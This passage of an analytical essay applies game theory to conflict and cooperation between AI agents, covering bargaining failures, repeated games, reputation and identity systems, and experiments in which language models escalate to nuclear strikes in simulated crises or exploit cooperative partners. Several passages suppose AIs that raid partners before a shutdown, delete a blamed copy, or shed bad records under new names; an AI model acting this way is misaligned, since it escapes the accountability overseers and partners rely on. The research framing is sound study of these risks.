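Keeping a war limited is a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best if they cooperate but each risks a loss if it cooperates alone. Here, restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to show it too. Human armies can spare each other's cities and civilians and expect the same in return. An AI may have no cities or civilians of its own, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Even tit for tat, which means treating others as they last treated you, requires some action that counts as doing the same thing back.

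Goldstein's proposed remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and more trade between humans and AI. He suggests creating focal points by giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, or by publishing "price lists" that match each human city to a computing cluster.

He restricts the argument to AI with roughly human-level power, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. In very unequal cases, the bargaining model still has a range of possible deals, but they offer the weaker side almost nothing. If A would win with probability 0.99 and lose 1 tonne by fighting, it won't accept less than 98 tonnes, and B might give up everything to avoid a war it would almost certainly lose.

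### How much of this applies to two AIs

Power shifts seem the most likely of Goldstein's problems to affect A and B. If both improve at the same rate, the odds of victory may stay the same, but one might receive a much better model or a large shipment of chips before the other. The danger of a fight is greatest if B expects A to improve first and can't share in the improvement.

Artificial agents could find it easier or harder to judge each other's strength. Two copies of the same model have similar abilities, reason in similar ways and are less likely to underestimate each other out of habit. Agents from different developers may know very little about each other's hidden tools. Neither pair would have much record of past wars to consult.

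Missing focal points seem less of a problem. Both AIs might have data centres, backups and power supplies, so they could agree to leave each other's backups alone. If developers trained both on human writing, they may also find the same solutions obvious. In the dispute over metal, a 70–30 split might stand out because it matches the odds, although B could propose 60–40, which is also within the range. An AI built by aliens, like the one in Alexander's story about clips and tacks, might not share any of these conventions.

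### Inspection and simulated war

An optimistic reply is that very capable AIs would find a way to save what a war would destroy. They could open themselves to inspection, or simulate the war and agree to abide by the result. If a simulation uses 2 tonnes and a real war would destroy 20, simulating saves 18 tonnes. If A fears that showing its secret weapon will make the weapon useless, B could first commit to giving A a larger share if an inspector confirms that the weapon exists.

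However, inspection has the same weakness here as in trade, because A could submit a program other than the one it runs. It could also leave some of its machines out of the simulation. Even mentioning a secret weapon may prompt B to look for one. A trusted inspector that reported only the odds and then deleted itself would help, but the agents would need to agree on who builds it. They would also have reason to arm before the inspection. If new weapons raise A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.75 and the agents split the metal according to the odds, the weapons get A 5 more tonnes even if it never uses them.

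Agents can also simulate a war either to pick a winner or to estimate the odds. If the winner of a single simulated war gets all the metal, B may lose the simulation and still have a 30% chance in a real war, which is worth 20 tonnes to it. B would then have reason to ignore the result, unless the simulation was good enough to show that it would lose the real war too. If the agents instead run many simulations to estimate the odds and split the metal 70–30, neither gains by fighting afterwards.

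More information won't solve a commitment problem. Inspection might even start a war by revealing that A is about to become much stronger. Powell similarly notes that in the 1930s Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

Jesse Clifton has studied how such failures could arise between advanced AIs. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, programs can reach efficient outcomes by disclosing private information on condition that the other side makes a suitable commitment. This is probably the best support for the optimistic reply, but it requires that agents can prove their private information and verify each other's commitments. Programs that can read each other's code might meet the second requirement.

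Clifton, Samuel Martin and DiGiovanni also point out in *When Would AGIs Engage in Conflict?* (2022) that AIs able to disclose information and make commitments won't necessarily use these abilities to avoid conflict. The ability to commit can even cause conflict. If A irrevocably commits to taking 78 tonnes while B commits to keeping 35, each hoping the other will give way, they will fight even though both know the bargaining range runs from 60 to 80.

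### Simulated crises with language models

Researchers have started to put language models in simulated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all. Every turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action that could differ from it. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

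In 95% of the games, at least one side chose a limited nuclear strike or an option higher on the scale. This figure somewhat overstates nuclear use, because two of the higher options are only threats. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

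Deadlines changed the results. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of these, it behaved with restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the next. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline.

These results give little evidence about whether the models would accept a deal in the bargaining range, because the game didn't include an option to agree on a split. The side that escalated further gained territory, and the other side lost the same amount. Some of the prompts also encouraged conflict. Under one, the side that hesitated would face annihilation, and under another, partial victory was ruled out. Escalation may be a sensible way to play in that setting.

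Still, the rules don't fully explain how the models behaved. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude, in a different scenario, reached multiple nuclear strikes within five turns. Payne warns that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings with confidence. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on arms control as well as escalation.

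*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each period, agents chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection. Four models each played 20 games under each of four conditions, for a total of 320.

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
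| Three agents instead of two | 81.3% |
| Two agents who knew there were 10 periods | 100% |
| Two agents who could send public messages | 42.5% |

Allowing messages had an effect in Chupilkin's experiment even though they weren't binding, whereas in Fearon's model B's non-binding statements about its costs don't change A's demand. But Chupilkin's agents had no hidden costs to lie about, and messages might help them coordinate on peace. Agents could read a message only in later periods, though, and almost all the wars in this condition began in the first, so the prospect of communicating seems to have reduced conflict more than anything the agents wrote. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds a benefit from non-binding messages, in games where models represent nations and send one short sentence each round before they act.

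Chupilkin cautions that the models' behaviour reflects their training and prompts, and doesn't claim that the results apply to states. The wording of a prompt may matter even when the incentives stay the same. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models read about nine rounds of escalation and choose only the final action. The prompts differ only in language, and the paper suggests asking in Japanese to avoid a nuclear strike. Translation doesn't change the odds of victory or the cost of war, so a model whose choice changes with the language isn't just comparing war with the alternatives, as Fearon's rational agents would.

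## Repeated dealings and reputation

Even after A and B have agreed on a split that both prefer to war, either may gain by breaking it. In a single round, an agent whose partner keeps the deal gets 5 by raiding and only 3 by keeping it too. Premise 4 is that agents can overcome this problem through repetition or binding commitment. Repetition works, even without trust or sympathy, when an agent that raids today loses more in later dealings than it gains from the raid.

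### Permanent retaliation

Suppose 100 tonnes of new metal arrive every year, with no known end, and each agent follows one rule: keep the deal until the other side raids, then raid every year from then on. With a discount factor *δ*, keeping the deal forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). An agent that raids now gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the deal is at least as good if 3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies in the same way as the choice between skimming and seizure:

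*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 30 and raiding is worth 14, but at 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and raiding is worth about 5.7. The threat is believable because once both agents expect raids, each does best by raiding.

A chance of being shut down lowers an agent's discount factor, just as impatience does, so a very patient AI that expects to be replaced may be a worse partner than a fairly impatient firm that expects to stay in business.

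### Tit for tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Under tit for tat, a more forgiving rule, an agent keeps the deal in the first round and then copies the other side's last move, so it answers one raid with one raid. This milder punishment deters only more patient agents. An agent that raids once and then accepts the retaliation gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 in each round. Tit for tat deters it only if 3 + 3*δ* ≥ 5, so *δ* must be at least 2/3.

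Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won the first tournament against 13 others. It won again in a field of 63, where the length of each match wasn't given in advance. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: tit for tat never defects first, retaliates, forgives, doesn't aim to outscore its partner, and is simple. It can't outscore its partner in any match, but it scored well with many partners.

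Reciprocity can do well, but how well depends on who else is playing. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament 25,000 times with the surviving programs. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate variant won 31%. The field suited tit for tat because entrants knew the first tournament's result, and many had written programs that cooperated with rules like it. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, tit for tat fell out of the top ten. In a field of 272 strategies, computer-trained ones took most of the top places, and the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th.

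### The folk theorem

Permanent retaliation and tit for tat are two of many ways to sustain cooperation. Each agent can guarantee itself at least 1 a year by always raiding, whatever the other does. According to the folk theorem, if the agents are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium for each pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives both agents more than this guaranteed amount.

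In the proof, the agents follow a plan that produces the chosen payoffs. If one departs from the plan, the other limits it to the payoff it can guarantee itself for long enough to cancel its gain. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) showed that two sufficiently patient agents can also make this punishment worth carrying out, because an agent that fails to punish is punished itself.

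The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. Raiding every year is also an equilibrium, however patient the two AIs are, because neither gains by keeping the deal if it expects the other to raid.

Some equilibria favor one side. Suppose A raids every second year while B always keeps the deal, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent raiding. A averages 4 a year and B averages 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, B accepts this, because a single successful raid would leave it with 1 a year from then on. At 0.8, B does better by raiding in a year when A keeps the deal, so the arrangement fails. Greater patience therefore allows A to exploit B in this case.

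### Extortionate strategies

One agent may be able to impose a lopsided outcome on the other. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes strategies that do this while remembering only the previous round. In one of them, A chooses its move with these probabilities.

| What happened last year | Chance that A keeps the deal |
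|---|---|
| Both kept the deal | 11/13 |
| A kept the deal and B raided | 1/2 |
| A raided and B kept the deal | 7/26 |
| Both raided | 0 |

A's long-run average payoff then exceeds 1 by three times as much as B's does, whatever B does. B does best by always keeping the deal, which gives A about 3.73 a year and B about 1.91. A could demand a larger multiple, but B's reward for cooperating would shrink towards nothing. Tit for tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with a multiple of one.

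If B only adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score, it will probably end up giving A what A wants. If B realises that A has chosen this strategy and might change it, B can hold out for better terms by refusing to cooperate, though this hurts both. That doesn't work if A has fixed its strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch". An artificial agent could fix its strategy by leaving a simple program to play for it.

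Extortionate strategies do badly against each other. If A and B each insist on three times the other's gain, both end up with a payoff of 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that such strategies don't last in evolving populations. But they can do well against people. In the experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs, and more than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. This happened only when the games were long and the people knew they were playing a computer.

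### A known last round

If A and B know that the metal will stop arriving after ten years, neither has anything to lose by raiding in the tenth year. Both will raid that year whatever happens in the ninth, so neither has a reason to keep the deal in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so both raid from the start.

A little doubt about the other side can change this. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is a program that keeps the deal until B raids, and a 90% chance that A always raids. Leaving discounting aside, B can expect 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.4 over the ten years if it always raids. If it instead keeps the deal until A raids, and otherwise raids only in the last year, it can expect 0.1 × 32 + 0.9 × 9 = 11.3. This would give a calculating A a reason to imitate the cooperative program for most of the ten years. However, Fudenberg and Maskin prove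 that different small doubts can support almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows, so doubt doesn't always lead to cooperation. Two copies of the same model may also know each other too well to have such doubts.

A scheduled shutdown may not be the last round for an AI. Suppose an AI, A, trades with a partner, B, and will be replaced by a successor. If A wants paperclips to exist and its successor will also make them, A has a reason to leave the successor a working deal with B. If A counts only the paperclips it makes itself, or the successor will make staples, B should expect A to raid it before the shutdown. The raid may come much earlier, because expecting betrayal in the last round gives each side a reason to betray in the round before, and so on back. A possible shutdown at an unknown date lowers A's discount factor but doesn't start this backward reasoning, because there is no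 known last round.

### Mistakes

B may raid by accident, or A may mistake a late delivery for a raid. If each agent makes such a mistake in 1% of years, permanent retaliation ends the deal after about 50 years on average. If both agents play tit for tat, one mistaken raid sets them taking turns raiding each other until another mistake breaks the pattern. In the long run they spend equal time in all four cells of the payoff table, so they average only 2.25 a year, however rare the mistakes are.

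More forgiving rules reduce the damage. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes two such rules. Generous tit for tat sometimes keeps the deal after a raid. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that gave a good result and otherwise changes it. But too much generosity makes raiding worthwhile. If B raids while A keeps the deal, B gains 2 this year, and it loses 3 next year if A retaliates. A very patient B will therefore raid unless A retaliates at least two-thirds of the time.

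Artificial agents may have complete logs of what each did, which would settle many disagreements. Logs are less useful for telling a real accident from a deliberate raid that B calls an accident. If A forgave every raid that B called an accident, B would have a reason to make that claim more often.

### Large groups and partners who can leave

When ten agents share a mine, it is harder to punish one that takes too much, because if the others respond by taking more themselves, they also hurt those that behaved well. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* notes that each member of a large group has very little control over the rest. Fudenberg and Maskin extend their theorem to more than two players, but only with an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who punish. Automated monitoring could help artificial agents by showing exactly who took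 what, so that the others could cut off only the agent that took too much, though whoever did so would still have to give something up.

Retaliation also fails if a raider can find a new partner every year. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) points to economic models in which starting over has to carry a penalty, such as low initial stakes with a new partner. Suppose each new partnership starts with a trial period in which each agent gets only 1 a year. If A raids an established partner, it gains 2 this year but loses 2 in each year of the next trial. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss from a one-year trial has a present value of 1.8, which is too little to deter A, but the loss from a two-year trial is 3.42, which is enough.

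Honest partners have to go through the trial too. Any one pair would do better by skipping it, but if every pair skipped it, agents could again gain by raiding one partner and moving on to the next. The problem could be worse among AI agents, since a program may be able to contact thousands of possible partners in an hour. But victims can also switch easily, so they can leave after the first raid.

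### Reputation among strangers

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can still cooperate if each can see how the other has treated third parties. Friedman and Resnick model a large population in which random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma each period. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its victim loses 1. Some players leave after each period, and newcomers replace them. If nobody can change names, players can sustain nearly full cooperation by defecting only against those who misbehaved in the previous period.

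If new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The players can prevent this by treating all newcomers badly. Under a rule that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who often defect against them. A new name then costs enough that nobody wants one. If a fraction *α* of the players leaves each period, the average payoff is about

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*),

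compared with 1 under full cooperation. This is about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each period and 0.86 if a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better in a large population with occasional mistakes. It might seem less wasteful to punish newcomers only after someone has misbehaved. But if a thousand players each make a mistake 1% of the time, about ten of them will misbehave by accident every period.

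Distrust of newcomers does more harm when players come and go quickly. Many AI agents exist for a single task, so they may not have time to earn trust or to benefit from it.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but one large enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor honest players. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each participant only one name per community. To protect privacy, it can sign a name without seeing it, as one might sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary must still tell whether two requests come from the same participant, which is harder with software than with people.

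Reputation can also increase the temptation to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models customers who entrust more business to an agent with a better reputation, which increases both its future fees and the amount it could steal. Suppose an agent earns 5% of the money it handles each round and could steal 60%. If it could never return after a theft, it would stay honest with a discount factor above about 0.92. But if it could rebuild the same business under a new name after ten rounds without income, it would give up at most eleven fees, or 55% of the money it handles in a round, to gain 60%, so theft would pay no matter how patient the agent is.

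Gatta and colleagues therefore consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. A deposit of 50% would reduce the gain from theft to 10%, so a patient agent that needs ten rounds to recover would stay honest. But the deposit ties up money, which makes honest work less profitable.

### Which agent bears the consequences

Retaliation or a bad reputation deters an agent only if it cares about whoever suffers the consequences. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna may even confess to what Betty did, so that Betty can carry on. To deter the twins, the law has to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

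AI systems can raise both problems. Suppose A runs ten copies of itself that share one goal. If partners blame only the copy that raided, A can delete it and send another. If they stop dealing with all ten, A loses ten deals. But A could also raid with all ten at once, which multiplies its gain by ten as well, so the required discount factor is again 1/2. If the copies have separate goals, blaming all ten makes each copy's reputation depend on the other nine, so each copy has less reason to behave well.

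If agent A merges with a third agent, its trading partner B needs to know whether the new agent will honour A's promises. If someone erases A's memory, A can no longer retaliate against those that cheated it, so partners that expect the erasure have less to fear from cheating A. An outside record of past dealings could solve this problem if A can consult it and trusts it.

An agent that doesn't care about its successor may still protect its reputation if it can sell that reputation. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which players can privately sell their names when they leave, which gives them a reason to behave well until then. An agent that wants paperclips might accept some now in return for its good name. The buyer's partners would then rely on a record that a different agent earned.

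### Identity systems for AI agents

Several proposals would give AI agents lasting identities and records that others can check. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest signed digital credentials. For example, a marketplace could sign a statement that an agent completed a sale, which the next buyer could verify. *The Agent Economy* (2026) adds signed records of misbehaviour and would let agents use their reputation as collateral. It also recommends a separate reputation for each type of work, since an agent that reviews code well may be bad at creative writing. *TessIndex* (2026) would permanently attach economic reputation to the identities of tools and services as well as agents.

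Signatures make a record difficult to alter, but they don't prove that it is true, so a buyer still has to trust whoever signed it. For example, an owner with a hundred agents could have them trade with and praise one another. An agent can also escape a record of misbehaviour by taking a new name, though it then loses any record of good work. Systems that require newcomers to earn trust are therefore harder to evade than blacklists.

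ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, has separate registries for agents' identities, customer feedback and outside validation. Gatta and colleagues point out that the standard gives an agent a lasting identifier without necessarily linking it to a real-world owner. Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways to make that link, including proof that a unique human is behind an account. They also say that regulators might revoke credentials or outlaw dealings with unregistered agents. These measures may give the owner a reason to prevent cheating without necessarily giving the AI a reason not to cheat.

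Arbel and colleagues want the law to influence AIs as well, so they propose "A-corps", companies that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official acts would require a digital certificate. The AIs running it would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste its assets. A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of money, so Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving one to behave like a single agent with fairly stable goals. A fine would then reduce something its AI managers want.

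For A and B, such a company could outlast any particular copy and keep its debts and reputation when the software changed. It would restrain an AI less if that AI were about to lose control of the company to a successor with different goals. An AI that could obtain computing power outside the system would also lose less from a fine.

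## Whether better reasoning makes agents cooperate more

Game theory predicts that better reasoners will cooperate more in some situations and less in others. They may cooperate more because the threat of retaliation or a bad reputation deters an agent only if the agent works out how a raid would hurt it later. In situations where better reasoning does increase cooperation, very capable AIs may cooperate most of all.

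### One round, many rounds and a known end

In a single round of the dilemma over the metal, raiding scores more points than keeping the deal, whatever the other side does. A good reasoner will see this and raid, while a poor one may misread the table and keep the deal. Two poor reasoners can therefore end up with 3 points each, when two good ones would get 1 each.

If new metal arrives every year with no known end, better reasoning can lead to cooperation, because an agent that looks beyond this year's payoff can see how much it would lose from retaliation. But the folk theorem allows many outcomes, and an agent that expects raids does best by raiding, however well it reasons.

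When both agents know which round is the last, better reasoning can undo cooperation. Suppose the metal will stop arriving after ten years, and A and B each think only one step ahead, so they raid only in the tenth year. Each gets 28 points over the ten years. If both think *k* steps ahead, they raid in the last *k* years and get 30 − 2*k* points each. Two agents that reason all the way back to the first year raid every year and get only 10 points each.

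### Intelligence and cooperation among people

Some of the best human evidence comes from *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019), which reports experiments with 792 people. In one treatment, participants took an intelligence test and returned on another day to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with others who had similar scores, without knowing how the groups had been formed. After each round, there was a 75% chance of playing another round with the same partner. The high- and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but the high-scoring groups eventually reached 80–90%, while the low-scoring groups stayed at about 40%.

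Defecting against a cooperative partner earned 50 points instead of 48, but mutual defection earned only 25. The low-scoring players were more likely to defect just after both sides had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but risked much more. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it felt right. They also did equally well in a repeated stag hunt, where leaving the hunt brings no short-term gain.

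When the chance of another round was only 50%, both groups cooperated little, apart from one high-scoring session. Cooperation was still possible in equilibrium, since with these payoffs the threat of permanent retaliation deters defection whenever another round is at least 8% likely. But trying to cooperate was riskier than when the chance of another round was 75%. If a partner either always defects or cooperates until the other side defects, trying to cooperate at 75% is worthwhile when the partner is at least 16% likely to be the cooperative type. At 50%, that minimum rises to 38%. Intelligence seems to have helped people maintain cooperation more than it helped them start it.

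This advantage may not carry over to AI, because a few lines of code can play tit for tat without mistakes. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes S#, a learning program that chose among ready-made strategies and exchanged simple messages with its partner. S# had no elaborate model of its partner's mind, but pairs of S# programs cooperated more than pairs of people, largely because the programs didn't abandon cooperation once it was established and usually did what they said they would.

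Intelligence can also reduce trust between unequal partners. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues) found that telling players how intelligent their partners were reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because it made the more intelligent players less trusting of weaker partners. An advanced AI that knows it is dealing with a much weaker model might also trust it less.

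### Tribal machines and perfectly rational ones

In Nautilus' *Is Tribalism a Natural Malfunction?*, the researcher Simon DeDeo describes a simulation he ran with John Miller. Simple programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the successful ones passed on their strategies with occasional small changes. One type of program took over for hundreds of generations, though DeDeo and Miller had expected tit for tat to win. It opened with a fixed code, such as cooperate, cheat, cheat, cooperate, cheat, cooperate. If its partner made the same moves, both cooperated from then on, but if the partner departed from the code even once, the program cheated forever. Eventually, so many copying errors built up in the code that the programs stopped recognising each other, and their society collapsed.

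DeDeo contrasts these programs with two perfectly rational agents. Since both face the same problem, they should reach the same answer, so each knows that if it cheats, the other will too. Both therefore cooperate. He places the tribal programs at one end of a spectrum and the perfect reasoners at the other, and suggests that tribalism may be a malfunction that any thinking system can have and might overcome.

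Both ends of this spectrum are open to question. DeDeo's argument treats the two agents' choices as linked because the agents are alike, which is a controversial departure from standard game theory. It also requires the agents to face the same problem, which a very strong A and a weak B do not.

The tribal programs weren't simply making a mistake either. With the payoffs from the metal example, a newcomer playing tit for tat would fail the code in the second round and get 51 points over 50 rounds, while one that knew the code would get 144. So a perfectly rational newcomer would use the code if it could. Better reasoning might still have ended some of the wars, because a program that went back to cooperating with a tit-for-tat player would soon get 3 points a round instead of 1. But cooperating would also have let its rivals survive, and the tribal programs had spread partly because outsiders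 did so badly. More intelligent agents might also invent codes that are harder to imitate.

### Language models that reason

Many recent language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Several experiments in 2025 found that these models cooperated less than models that answered directly. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave pairs of related models a single prisoner's dilemma, with 100 trials for each model.

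| Developer and models | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95% | 16% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on) | 100% | 96% |

Reasoning also reduced GPT-4o's cooperation in a public goods game, where players can pay into a pot that grows and is then shared equally. The group does best if everyone pays, but each player does better by keeping its own money. GPT-4o paid 96% of the time when it answered directly, but only 33% when it first reasoned through 15 steps.

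In a single round, this is what theory predicts. The results were more worrying when groups of four played for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o models averaged 3,932 points, while groups of o1 models averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions, but everyone earned less as the number of o1 models rose. Li and Shirado didn't tell the models that the game would repeat, so that they couldn't just recall advice about repeated games. This also gave o1 less reason to consider later rounds.

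In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each agent got 20 tokens a round and could pay some of them into a pot that grew by 60%. If all seven agents shared one pot, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it paid in. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or fine each other. A fine cost 1 token to impose and took 3 from its target.

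Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't use extended reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in a similar experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. It gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time, and its stated reason was often that this maximised its own payoff. But more reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although it was run only once at the high setting, where it earned the least of any model. The agents couldn't build individual reputations, because their labels changed every round.

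*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested whether language models respond to the chance of another round. In its tournaments, the models played against each other and against simple strategies such as tit for tat, and the more successful players gained copies after each phase. The payoffs were the same as in the metal example, so permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if another round is at least 50% likely.

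| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the theory well, but GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when this no longer made sense, and died out. The tournament ended with 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of suspicious tit for tat, which opens by defecting. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a second run might have had different survivors, but the gap between 2% and 96% is too large to be due to chance.

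### What changed with the models of 2026

Newer models defect in a single dilemma whether or not they use reasoning, so the contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models has largely disappeared there. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. All except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected in single-round games. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but this doesn't look like goodwill, because in some cases it recognised the best move and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

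Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. In one version, agents met the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round. In another, partners changed every round but agents could see their records. Agents could also hand their move to a mediator with published rules, such as cooperating only if everyone else did the same. They could also agree on contracts that moved points between players depending on what each did. For example, if A and B agreed that a lone raider must pay its victim 3 points, keeping the deal would be the best move whatever the other did.

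The next table shows the average gain over mutual defection, as a percentage of the gain from full cooperation. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which models with higher scores became more common.

| Rules | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their records | 32% | not tested |
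| New partners, with their records and those of their past partners | 23% | not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The models mostly justified their decisions by their own interests, so these results support the idea that capable agents can recognize when cooperation benefits them. But in theory, full cooperation is possible under all of these rules except the single round, and the models did much better under some than others. Reputation worked poorly, and extra information about a partner's history made it work worse. Cooperation under reputation even rose when the chance of another round fell, although in theory it should have fallen too.

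Newer reasoning models can cooperate well in repeated games. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, models played 20 rounds against scripted partners. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time overall, while three older, non-reasoning models cooperated between 43% and 57% of the time. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Cooperation was 62% when a partner's advertised reputation was good and 42% when it was bad. The newer models cooperated every time in the harmony game, unlike the older ones.

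Reasoning may not have caused these improvements. The newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training, and they had to explain every decision, which the older ones didn't in the main runs. Newer models with less time to reason still beat the older ones in the harmony game. A cleaner test would change only the amount of reasoning, as Li and Shirado did with GPT-4o.

The newer models differed most clearly in the last of the 20 rounds. With a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not always if the reputation was bad.

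In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. Their average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in tests of coordination and strategic depth. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was.

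These models played cooperation games with a known length of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, much like the agent that thinks one step ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, while people typically do so 10–20% of the time. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, which is the fully reasoned answer, but this may have been a habit, since it cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

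In 2025, Google's models seemed ruthless and OpenAI's trusting, but that contrast hasn't lasted. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. At Google, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these comparisons are rough, because most of the largest models played only scripted opponents, once per condition, while the smaller models also played each other. Still, a firm that upgrades its agent can't assume the new version will treat partners the same way.

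### Cooperation that ignores the incentives

An agent may cooperate without understanding that cooperation benefits it. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with probability *p*.

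If everyone pays an equal share, each player keeps 20 units. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when *p* is above one half, and paying achieves nothing when *p* is zero.

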